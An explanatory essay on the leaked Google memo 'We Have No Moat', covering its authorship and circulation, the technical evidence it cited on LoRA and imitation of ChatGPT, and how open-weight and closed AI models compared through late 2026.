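# Luke Sernau and the leaked Google memo "We Have No Moat"

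## Who wrote the memo, and how did it become public?

"We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI" is an internal Google document from the spring of 2023. The author, whom Bloomberg named as the engineer Luke Sernau, warned colleagues that freely available AI models would overtake those of Google and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and urged Google to join the people building them. The newsletter SemiAnalysis published the leaked text on 4 May 2023, in a post bylined Dylan Patel and Afzal Ahmad. It spread through Silicon Valley within a day, and later writers have borrowed its title for their own arguments.

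### Moats, weights and licences

In business, a moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from taking a company's customers or profits. The investor Warren Buffett popularized the metaphor. In Fortune, Daniel (2023), *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*, compared a good business to a castle whose moat may be low costs from scale, a patent, a market that is expensive to enter, or a famous brand. In a 1999 article for the same magazine, Buffett cared most about how long an advantage would last. Daniel took the memo's title as a reference to Buffett. That is plausible, but Buffett's name does not appear in the memo, and the word "moat" appears only in the title. In the body, Sernau writes that Google has no "secret sauce", which is a narrower claim about technical know-how.

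The know-how concerned large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to predict what comes next in a passage of text. Developers set those numbers by training the model. The first round of training uses a very large body of text, costs far more than anything that follows, and produces a base model, which can continue a passage fluently but has not been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Fine-tuning is further, cheaper training that adapts an existing model to a task or style. Anyone who gets hold of a good base model can therefore skip the expensive first round and start with fine-tuning.

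Developers decide whether to release a model's trained weights. OpenAI and Google kept their chatbots' weights private, so customers could use the models only through the companies' own products or a paid connection. Such models are called closed. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machine and fine-tune them, and the developer cannot withdraw copies already in circulation. Full open source is a stricter standard, since it also requires the code, enough information about the training data for others to study and rebuild the model, and a licence that permits use for any purpose. Sernau wrote "open source" throughout, although much of the work he admired was built on weights that nobody had permission to use commercially.

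### Google and Meta in early 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after Google had spent years working on the same kind of technology. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI division, said in The Verge's podcast interview *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* (10 July 2023) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had language models of roughly equal ability at the time, and that the public's appetite for them surprised him.

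Google responded with its own chatbot, Bard, which it introduced in February 2023. Daniel reported that errors had plagued Bard since its release. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had built ChatGPT into its search engine, Bing. Google had announced a plan to add Bard to its own search engine but had not done so by early May. That spring Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, merged the company's two large AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. Google Brain had worked close to Google's products. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, was best known for programs that mastered Go and predicted the shapes of proteins. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. When the interviewer suggested that ChatGPT had forced the merger, Hassabis accepted the order of events but called the connection indirect.

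Google was watching OpenAI when Meta, the owner of Facebook, released a language model called LLaMA on 24 February 2023. Meta published the code but not the weights, which researchers had to apply for, and the licence ruled out commercial use. LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, which were small by the standards of the largest models of the day. But Meta had trained it for a long time relative to its size, and it performed well for a model that took so little computing power to run. It was a base model, with no fine-tuning for instructions or conversation.

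Within a week somebody leaked the weights. The timeline attached to the memo dates the leak to 3 March, while Bloomberg and Fortune both placed it roughly in February. Meta's licence still formally applied, but anyone with a suitable computer could now experiment with a capable base model. Over the next six weeks, university groups, start-ups and hobbyists released one adaptation after another. (Meta published the weights of later versions itself.) Sernau wrote his memo in the middle of these releases.

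### From an internal post to a newsletter

Most of what the public knows about how the memo circulated inside Google comes from one news story. Love, Metz and Alba (2023), in *'We have no secret sauce'*, reported for Bloomberg on 5 May that Sernau had published the document on an internal Google system in early April, and that employees had shared it thousands of times over the following weeks. The figure came from a single person, who asked for anonymity because Google had not authorised them to discuss internal matters. It suggests that many people found the memo worth passing on, but there is little evidence of how many agreed with it. The newsletter Latent Space described the memo that month as a sign of panic inside Google and compared it to a famous internal complaint written in 2011 by the engineer Steve Yegge. But the memo was one engineer's opinion, and its wide readership does not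 establish the mood of the company.

An anonymous person posted the text on a public server on the chat platform Discord and gave SemiAnalysis permission to republish it. It is not publicly known whether that person worked at Google or whether Sernau knew about the leak.

Patel and Ahmad (2023) made the memo famous with *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. In a short preface, they wrote that the document came from a researcher within Google and that they had verified its authenticity, but they did not describe how. They said they had changed the formatting and removed links to internal web pages. They stressed that the memo was one employee's opinion and not the company's. They also said that they disagreed with it, as did other researchers they had asked, and promised subscribers a separate piece with their own views.

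Readers that day had little other evidence that the memo was real. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) wrote in *Leaked Google document* that the account of the source was vague but the text looked real, and that the analysis would hold up even if it were not. SemiAnalysis had kept the memo's external links, and Willison found one to a post on his own blog. Other details fit an author writing for colleagues. Sernau proposed releasing small "ULM variants" without explaining what ULM was, and when he mentioned a company called Cerebras, he warned readers not to confuse it with "our own Cerebra". A careful forger could have invented these details, but two months later Hassabis also said he thought the memo was real, and there is now little reason to doubt it.

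The evidence for when the memo was posted inside Google is inconsistent. Love and colleagues put the posting in early April, which fits Sernau's statement in the body of the memo that "barely a month" had passed since the community got hold of LLaMA at the beginning of March. But the timeline at the end of the published text runs to 15 April, where it lists a chat model and training dataset from Open Assistant, a volunteer project. A memo posted in early April could not have contained that entry when it was posted. Patel and Ahmad mentioned no additions to the text, and neither they nor Bloomberg's reporters explained the mismatch.

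### The name on the memo

SemiAnalysis did not name the memo's author. Bloomberg named him as Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer, and quoted the memo as his work. Love and colleagues did not say how they had identified him, and they cited their anonymous source only for the number of times the memo had been shared. Sernau did not respond to their request for comment. Later the same day, Daniel also named Sernau in Fortune without citing further evidence, and received no reply from him or Alphabet. The attribution therefore rests on Bloomberg's reporting, but it is probably right, because Bloomberg printed it without qualification and Sernau appears never to have disputed it.

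Some scholarly papers mistakenly attribute the memo to Patel and Ahmad because their bylines are on the SemiAnalysis post. Both are outside analysts who published the memo but expressly rejected its argument.

### What Google said

Google's spokesperson gave Bloomberg no comment on the memo's content. The reporters instead quoted Pichai, who had told investors on a recent earnings call that a decade of investment and breakthroughs in AI had left the company well placed. Pichai was not responding to Sernau, but his assessment is hard to reconcile with Sernau's.

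The fullest response from a senior figure came in July, when Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of The Verge, asked Hassabis in the interview whether the memo was real. Patel said in his introduction to the episode that Hassabis had confirmed it, but Hassabis's answer was less definite. He said "I think that memo was real", and that Google engineers often write such documents, some of which leak and spread. He advised against taking it too seriously, and described such documents as opinions that were interesting to hear before the company decided what to do. He said he had not read this one in detail but disagreed with its conclusions.

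If Hassabis meant that as a rebuttal, it is a weak one, since a person who has not read an argument closely cannot say where it fails. He did point out that Google and DeepMind had long given work away, including the design of the transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models) and AlphaFold (DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures). His reasons against further openness were commercial considerations and the danger that malicious users would repurpose powerful systems they could never have built. He said he would bet on Google over its competitors because of the number of breakthroughs its researchers had produced in the previous ten years. Sernau had not denied that record. He had complained that departing staff carried the company's knowledge to its rivals and that outsiders could now afford to do their own research, and Hassabis addressed neither point.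 Hassabis ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he stepped down to become the unit's chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

### Sernau's published work

Little about Sernau's career is public. Baker City Herald's *Google Employee Makes Scathing Criticism* (2023), a short news item from the days after the leak, cites his LinkedIn page, which lists him as a senior software engineer at Google since March 2019. The article also names him as founder and chief executive of BetterEngineering.org. Nothing in the record suggests that he helped set the Google strategy he wrote about.

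His research since then has been technical. The paper by Sernau, Bonacina and Saurous (2024), in *All Random Features Representations are Equivalent*, on which his affiliation is Google DeepMind, deals with a bottleneck in transformers. To process a text, a transformer compares every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) with every other one, a step that researchers call attention, so that doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work. One remedy is to replace the comparison of two items x and y, written K(x, y), with an average over random draws ω:

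K(x, y) = E[φ(x, ω) φ(y, ω)]

Here E stands for the average, and φ is a function that the designer chooses. The product on the right separates x from y, so a computer can add up the φ terms for the whole text once and reuse the sum for each new comparison. The work then grows only in proportion to the text's length. This introduces sampling error, because in practice one estimates the average from a limited number of draws. Several groups had competed to find versions of φ with less error.

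Sernau and colleagues left φ alone and asked how best to make the draws. They proved that the error is smallest when one draws each ω with a probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by

√( E[φ(x, ω)²] · E[φ(y, ω)²] )

and then reweights the results so that the average stays correct. In plain terms, one samples most often where φ tends to be large. If x and y come from the same distribution, the error that remains for each draw is

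E[ K(x, x) K(y, y) − K(x, y)² ]

and φ has dropped out of the expression. Every choice of φ is then as good as every other, provided one samples in the best way, and the competition to find a better φ loses its point. The paper is pure theory and reports no experiments.

The theory was difficult to put into practice because the best sampling distribution depends on the data and is often hard to draw from. *Data-Aware Random Feature Kernel for Transformers* (Farzam, Mobahi and colleagues, 2026), which Sernau wrote with three others, addresses this by having the model learn during training which directions the random draws should favour. In experiments on Gemma, a family of Google language models, the method narrowed the performance gap between exact attention and the approximation, which takes less compute. It helped most when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model instead of training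 a new one. The paper, dated 5 March 2026, still lists Sernau at Google DeepMind, almost three years after the leak. The memo also discussed adapting existing models cheaply, but neither paper deals with business strategy or the case for releasing weights, and Sernau appears to have made no public comment on the memo since it came out.

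## What did the memo argue, and how good was its evidence?

Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI could keep a technical lead in language models. In the text Patel and Ahmad published, he conceded that Google's models were still slightly better, but he thought the gap was closing fast because outsiders could now improve a good model in days for about $100. The evidence for some of his claims was much better than for others.

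### The claims

Sernau argued that technical secrets do not last. Google researchers regularly left for other companies, so he assumed that competitors knew whatever Google knew. Research institutions around the world were also building on each other's work, and together they could try far more ideas than one company.

Cheap fine-tuning allows many people to improve the same model at once. Sernau wrote that training and experiments that once took a large research laboratory now needed only "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop". He had good evidence that more people now had access to language models. Hobbyists were running them on a Pixel phone at five tokens (word fragments) a second, and running LLaMA on a MacBook after rounding its weights to save memory.

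His boldest claim was that fast work on small models beats slow work on giant ones. If thousands of people can each improve a 13-billion-parameter model within a day, their improvements should eventually overcome the head start of a 540-billion-parameter model, the size he gave for Google's efforts. He also thought small, carefully chosen datasets could replace very large ones, since many of the new projects got good results from only tens of thousands of training examples.

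The memo concluded that people will not pay for a restricted model when a free, unrestricted one is about as good. Few would dispute this, but people disagree about whether the free models of spring 2023 were that good, or soon would be.

Sernau's precedent was image generation. OpenAI kept its image generator, DALL-E, closed, while anyone could download its rival Stable Diffusion. Users built interfaces, marketplaces and product integrations around Stable Diffusion, and Sernau judged that DALL-E had become increasingly irrelevant. He saw the same two causes in language: LoRA, and an advance that made good models cheaper to build. The advance for images was latent diffusion, which operates mainly on a compressed version of the picture. The advance for language was Chinchilla, a DeepMind result showing that a smaller model trained on more text can outperform a larger one that used the same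 computing power. He added that it "remains to be seen" whether language models would follow the same path.

The comparison with image models is suggestive, but images are a favourable case. Anyone can see whether a picture is attractive, and a model that draws only anime is useful to people who want anime. Many uses of a language model depend on facts and reasoning, and a wrong answer can look just like a right one.

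### How LoRA works

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed the technique at Microsoft. A language model keeps most of its weights in large grids of numbers, called matrices. Take one matrix W with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning can change every number in it. LoRA freezes W and learns a correction instead:

W′ = W + BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product has the same shape as W. Whoever trains the model chooses the number r, called the rank, which is small. B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. Training then adjusts only A and B to reduce the model's errors on the training examples. Afterwards one can add BA to W permanently, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original, or keep A and B in a small separate file and swap in another pair when the task changes.

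Suppose d and k are both 4,096. W then holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A together hold 4,096 × 8 + 8 × 4,096 = 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. Sernau put the reduction at up to "several thousand". For a square matrix the factor is d/(2r), so the largest possible reduction here is 2,048, at rank 1. In OpenAI's much larger GPT-3, whose corresponding matrices are 12,288 wide, rank 1 gives 6,144. Hu and colleagues achieved a larger reduction with GPT-3 by also leaving most of its matrices unchanged. They cut the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

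LoRA mainly saves memory. Full fine-tuning stores extra working numbers for every weight it trains, while LoRA stores them only for A and B. LoRA reduces computation by only about a third, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, because every example still has to pass through the whole frozen model. But hobbyists had been held back by a lack of memory. With LoRA, the programmer Eric Wang could fine-tune LLaMA within hours on one consumer graphics card.

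### Do small updates add up?

Sernau called LoRA updates "stackable". One person can teach a model to follow instructions, and the next can start from the result and add dialogue or tool use. His mathematics is right. A rank-8 update can change a matrix in only eight independent directions, but the ranks of successive updates can add up, so 512 of them could in principle sum to a full-rank change to a 4,096-wide matrix.

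The stacked model would not necessarily be as capable as a larger one, or as one trained from scratch. Rank counts the directions in which the weights have moved and does not measure whether the moves were useful. Hundreds of updates that adjust a chatbot's tone could reach full rank without adding any knowledge of chemistry, and later updates can damage what earlier ones taught. The saving also disappears, since 512 updates contain 33.6 million numbers, twice as many as W. Sernau would no doubt have replied that a crowd can share the work, but he cited no experiment in which stacked updates had raised a small model to the level of a giant one.

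*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) later measured how much performance a single LoRA update loses compared with full fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for programming and mathematics. Some runs used questions paired with answers, and others used up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or mathematical text, which is closer to how a base model first learns. The table shows the share of test problems solved, with LoRA at rank 256, the highest they tried.

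| Training material | Best LoRA result | Best full fine-tuning result |
|---|---|---|
| Programming questions and answers | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Raw code | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Raw mathematical text | 20.3% | 29.3% |

High-rank LoRA was about as good as full fine-tuning at teaching the model to answer questions, and clearly worse at teaching it a large body of new material. At the more common rank of 16, it also fell behind on programming questions, scoring 35.8% after four passes through the data. The weight changes from full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings allow. Models trained with LoRA generally kept more of their earlier abilities, though that advantage may partly reflect how the researchers set the size of each training step. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that in experiments on the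 small model GPT-2, full fine-tuning with smaller steps could beat LoRA at both learning and remembering.

The results from Thinking Machines support Sernau's argument more. The company tested ranks from 1 to 512 on newer models and found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, as long as it was applied to every layer. LoRA fell behind when the data exceeded the update's capacity. In reinforcement learning, where a model tries problems and learns from its score, even rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning, because a score carries very little information. In one experiment the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, that is about 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 update to the model had 3 million adjustable numbers to store them in.

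Sernau was right that LoRA is a good way to adapt a model. The evidence is much weaker for his suggestion that developers could use a series of cheap updates to avoid the cost of a full training run, because LoRA performs worst with the large amounts of new material that such a run provides.

### The models of spring 2023

Sernau's evidence that free models had nearly caught up came from a handful of projects released in the weeks after the LLaMA leak. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes how a team from several universities fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, at a training cost of about $300. The team put 80 questions to Vicuna and other chatbots and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, score the answers out of ten. Vicuna earned 638 points in total, 92% of ChatGPT's 693, and GPT-4 rated its answer equal to or better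 than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions.

Sernau called the evaluation method "suspect", and LMSYS called it "non-scientific". An AI judge may reward a fluent answer that is wrong, and LMSYS noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics. The test could show that Vicuna's answers looked much like ChatGPT's on a small set of questions, but not that the two models were equally capable. LMSYS listed reasoning, mathematics and factual accuracy among Vicuna's weaknesses. Vicuna is also poor evidence for LoRA, because the team retrained all of the model's weights.

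Human judges compared ChatGPT with Koala, a Berkeley chatbot that cost about $100 to train. Sernau reported that more than half the time they either preferred Koala or had no preference, and he concluded in a heading that "real humans can't tell the difference". The figure does not support that conclusion. It would also be true if the judges had preferred ChatGPT 48% of the time and Koala 22%, with no preference in the remaining 30%, and ChatGPT would then have won more than twice as often as Koala. Judges who had no preference may also have been able to tell the answers apart. Sernau did not give the number of judges or questions.

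The closest result came from Open Assistant, whose answers volunteers preferred 48.3% of the time, against 51.7% for ChatGPT. Sernau headed this entry "Open Source RLHF at ChatGPT Levels". RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rank highly. But The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the launch models had not yet gone through RLHF. *OpenAssistant*, an article on the technology site Heise, suggested that people liked the model partly because it censored less than ChatGPT, which is an advantage to some users but not evidence of equal skill.

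Harder tests showed a much larger gap. A later version of the project's paper, *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), reported that a 12-billion-parameter Open Assistant model solved 10% of a set of programming problems, while ChatGPT solved 72%. A larger Open Assistant model outranked ChatGPT in a rating based on Vicuna's test, by 1,192 points to 1,110, but solved only 9% of the programming problems.

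LLaMA-Adapter was Sernau's example of cheap work on models that handle pictures as well as text. In *LLaMA-Adapter*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2023) left the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA unchanged and trained 1.2 million added parameters to make it follow instructions. This took an hour on eight data-centre processors, which is cheap but well beyond a laptop. Sernau credited the model with a record on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, many of them with pictures. The version that could read pictures had 1.8 million trained parameters and scored 85.2%, slightly above GPT-4's 84.0% and below the human average of 88.4%. It was trained on about 12,000 questions from the same benchmark, so the result shows that a cheaply trained add-on can do well on a narrow task when there are plenty of examples, but not that the model matched GPT-4's general ability.

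The record is doubtful. *SCITUNE* (2023) lists a score of 91.7% for a 770-million-parameter model called Multimodal-CoT. That model's paper, *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2023), came out in February, a month before LLaMA-Adapter.

### Imitating ChatGPT

Many of these projects used distillation, in which developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers who own the teacher can also train the student on the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which carries much more information than the chosen token alone. Outsiders normally saw only ChatGPT's finished text, so they used a more limited form of distillation that researchers often call "imitation."

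In May 2023, a Berkeley group that included all seven of Koala's authors published a careful test of the memo's argument. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) cited the memo as an example of the growing belief that closed models would soon have no advantage. The group fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. About 70 paid raters then compared the models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which.

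The raters judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. That result alone would have supported Sernau's view, but imitation brought little or no improvement on tests with known correct answers in general knowledge, factual recall and programming. On Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before fine-tuning and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. Using a larger base model helped, but adding more imitation data did not.

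The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before fine-tuning and 81% of the time after fine-tuning on the largest amount of imitation data. The answers were well organized and confident, and raters without specialist knowledge often missed the errors. This casts doubt on every preference test that Sernau cited.

The study had limits. The researchers did not know what was in ChatGPT's training data, so it may have included some of the test questions, which would have inflated ChatGPT's scores. They also tried only simple fine-tuning on finished answers, and reinforcement learning might have done better. Imitation did work well on a narrow target. When the researchers trained the same LLaMA on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the factual test, its score rose from 20 to 27. Small datasets could therefore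 do part of what Sernau hoped. They could teach a style or a specific task, but not the broad knowledge that a model acquires in its first training.

### Who supplies the base model and the examples?

Sernau's argument depends on someone else continuing to pay for strong base models. The $300 cost of training Vicuna excludes the 135,000 processor-hours used to train LLaMA, the model it was built on, which is roughly 700 times what the Vicuna team used. Sernau argued that the community no longer depended on LLaMA, because the chip company Cerebras had just released models it had trained from scratch. But he compared those models only with other copies of GPT-3, which was by then almost three years old. He also pointed out that Meta had a reason to keep releasing models, since it could build outsiders' improvements into its own products. That incentive was plausible, but in spring 2023 it didn't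 guarantee that Meta or anyone else would give away a much more expensive model.

The claim about stacking is also weaker once a better base model arrives, because a LoRA update is a correction to one particular set of weights and contributors have to train it again for the new model. Retraining is inexpensive because they can reuse their datasets, but the biggest improvements would then come from whoever pays for the next base model.

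The argument also relied on open models trained on the outputs of closed ones. Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) describes a version of LLaMA that was trained on 52,000 examples generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and behaved much like that model. Zhang and colleagues reused the examples for LLaMA-Adapter, and Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Open Assistant was the main exception, since more than 13,500 volunteers had written and rated its conversations. Companies can forbid the use of their outputs for training, but they can hardly stop users from posting conversations online, so this supply of training data was fairly secure. A more serious problem is that a model trained only to imitate another can seldom do much better than the original. Imitation might explain how free models catch up with ChatGPT, but it would not easily explain how they could "eclipse" OpenAI, as Sernau predicted.

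### Compute, distribution and data

The strongest objection in May 2023 was that Google and OpenAI could afford far more computing power than the community, and could use it to train base models that nobody else would give away. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the companies best placed to keep an advantage were those that could pull ahead in capability through data, computing power or better algorithms. Sernau could reply that most users need only a model that is good enough, not the best one. This is reasonable for routine writing, but much less so for work where a better answer is worth a lot of money. Google could also apply every published fine-tuning trick to its larger models, while the community could not download Google's weights. Published methods therefore helped both sides, as Sernau assumed when he advised Google to learn from outsiders.

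The memo's largest omission was distribution. Google could put a model into the search engine and phone operating system that people already used, as Microsoft had done with Bing. Free weights still need hardware and someone to set them up. Gudibande and colleagues described ChatGPT as faster, cheaper and more accurate than LLaMA. Alpaca and Vicuna were also not licensed for commercial use, which mattered a good deal to businesses that might have paid Google, though little to hobbyists. Sernau expected properly licensed models to improve. He also urged Google to consider "where our value add really is", which leaves open the possibility that Google had a moat outside its models, despite the memo's title.

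Google had private data on what people search for, and the owner of any popular chatbot can learn from its users' conversations. Sernau argued that quality mattered more than quantity and that good datasets were freely available. The imitation study supports him on fine-tuning data, which outsiders could approximate by questioning the finished product, but not on the much larger body of text used to train a base model. His argument was therefore a bigger problem for a start-up that had adapted someone else's model with a private dataset than for Google.

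## Did the forecast come true, and was the advice to Google sound?

In his memo, Sernau predicted that freely available models would become better than Google's and OpenAI's, and that customers would stop paying for closed models once free ones were about as good. By December 2026, open-weight models had come within a few months of the best closed ones but had not overtaken them, and the leading closed developers were earning tens of billions of dollars a year. But open-weight models have taken over a good deal of routine work, and they limit what anyone can charge for it.

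### The capability gap since 2023

In August 2026 SemiAnalysis, the newsletter that had published the memo, retested the leading models of each period. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) averaged each model's scores on four tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge, on a scale where 100 was the period's best result. Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, scored 39.9, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, scored 75.7. The closed models' lead was therefore much larger than the "slight" one Sernau had conceded that spring.

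Meta's Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024 with a score of 86. In December 2024, V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 94.1, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But OpenAI had already released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek followed with its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

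*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in months as the time between the day a developer published a model's weights and the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. The scores come from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag at release |
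|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

The lag then grows by a day for every day without a better open-weight model. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, with a score of 337 against 368 for the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The calculation also leaves out models that companies have finished but not released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later, according to Cloutier and colleagues, so a company's lead can be longer than the calculated lag.

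The result depends heavily on the choice of tests. Raschka's 130 days for R1 are counted from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. On the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 was still 12.1 points behind OpenAI's model, and DeepSeek caught up only with an updated version in May 2025, a lag of eight and a half months. In their tests, DeepSeek V3 was almost level with the seven-month-old GPT-4o, but *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and puts V3 9.8 months behind. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. It estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026, and its earlier estimate was three months. The current gap in points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

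Cloutier and colleagues think open-weight developers are catching up faster. They divide the period into three eras and report that the time needed to match the first closed model of each era has halved from each era to the next. Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the last figure depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, but no open-weight model passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had scored higher on the same tests, until six months after its release. Anthropic had also released two successors to Opus 4.5 by the time Kimi K2.6 matched it. Nathan Lambert, who researches and builds open-weight models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, was more sceptical, arguing in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (February 2026) that a lag of about six months was holding steady.

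Private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot download, showed a lag almost twice as long as public ones did in the first half of 2026. Public questions spread online and can end up in training data, and developers can build practice tasks that closely resemble well-known tests. Closed developers do this too, but Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes Chinese developers as slightly more focused on benchmark scores than their American competitors. Part of the difference may come from how private tests are run. Testers often use an outside host for open-weight models to keep their questions secret from the developer, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should.

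Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 in the SemiAnalysis tests, but the staff kept using Fable for their daily work, so a benchmark lead alone does not settle which model is better. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) ranks Kimi K3 first for building web pages but puts Fable 5 clearly ahead in professional office work. Sernau's prediction that open-weight models would overtake closed ones has therefore failed so far. His critics should be surprised too, because the largest American companies have far more computing power, yet their lead has not obviously grown.

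### Did small models win?

Sernau wanted Google to concentrate on models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, which people could improve quickly and cheaply. The open-weight models that came closest to the best closed ones were much larger. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, 140 times Sernau's limit. Well-funded companies built both. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1's base model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). Outside analysts have questioned that figure, but even $5.6 million is far more than hobbyists could spend.

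Small models have improved a great deal, though. Epoch AI scores Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at about 145, and the GPT-4 of March 2023 at 126. At four bits per weight, the 35-billion-parameter model takes up 17.5 gigabytes and fits on an expensive consumer graphics card. Someone at home can therefore run a model that beats the best one in the world at the time of the memo, at least on benchmarks.

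The large models improved as well. In September 2026, by Mozilla's count, the best model that could run on a single graphics processor was 23 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's main index. The best that could run on one server was ten points behind, and Kimi K3 was only three behind. The 23-point gap may not matter to a user who needs a summary of an email, but it probably does to one who wants an AI agent to work on a large program for hours.

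Sernau was right that small models would become useful, but he expected many outsiders to improve them through cheap updates. Most of the strong small models instead came from companies that also train large ones. In February 2026, Lambert reported that businesses were still asking for small models specialised in repetitive tasks, and suggested one open-weight model with a separate add-on for each skill. This is close to what Sernau described, but Lambert was still listing it as a gap in the market nearly three years after the memo.

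### Would customers keep paying?

The industry analyst Patience (2026) reported in the newsletter *Edition 15* that Anthropic had told prospective investors its revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% on the previous quarter. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year. Moonshot's was about $300 million a year in June, shortly before Kimi K3 came out. Profits are harder to judge. Anthropic reported an adjusted operating margin of 11%, but its draft prospectus reportedly shows a net loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of the year, mostly because of how it accounts for its financing. Investors were still discussing a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more for Anthropic.

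Figures for usage look much better for Sernau. OpenRouter is a marketplace through which software developers send requests to many companies' models, and switching between them takes little effort. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, estimated its weekly traffic in tokens:

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
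| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

The four American companies lost most of their share while their traffic grew almost fortyfold. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

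But OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That means it handled more in two days than OpenRouter did in a week. OpenRouter's figures also exclude people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy from a developer under contract. Token counts don't measure revenue either, since a cheap model can process a huge amount of text for very little money.

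Businesses also try open-weight models more often than they come to rely on them. In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their software. Of the developers, 79% used open-weight models and 71% used closed ones. But only 51% of open-weight users ran the models in finished products, compared with 63% of closed-model users. Large companies were much more likely than small ones to put closed models into production (73% against 54%), while company size made little difference for open-weight models. Developers cited computing costs, security and maintenance as difficulties more often than poor performance. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, so it had no reason to exaggerate these problems.

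Taboga argues that a free model of similar quality does not simply replace a paid one because customers buy a working service, which includes the tools around the model, enough hardware to run it quickly, and somebody to hold responsible when it fails. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it could not meet demand. Investors seem to have reasoned similarly. Over the three days around the release, shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that mainly sell models, fell 35% and 17%. Alphabet, which also has a search engine, a cloud business and a phone system, lost 6.5%, and Alibaba lost less than 1%. A war and a wider fall in chip shares also affected the market on those days, so the figures are suggestive at best.

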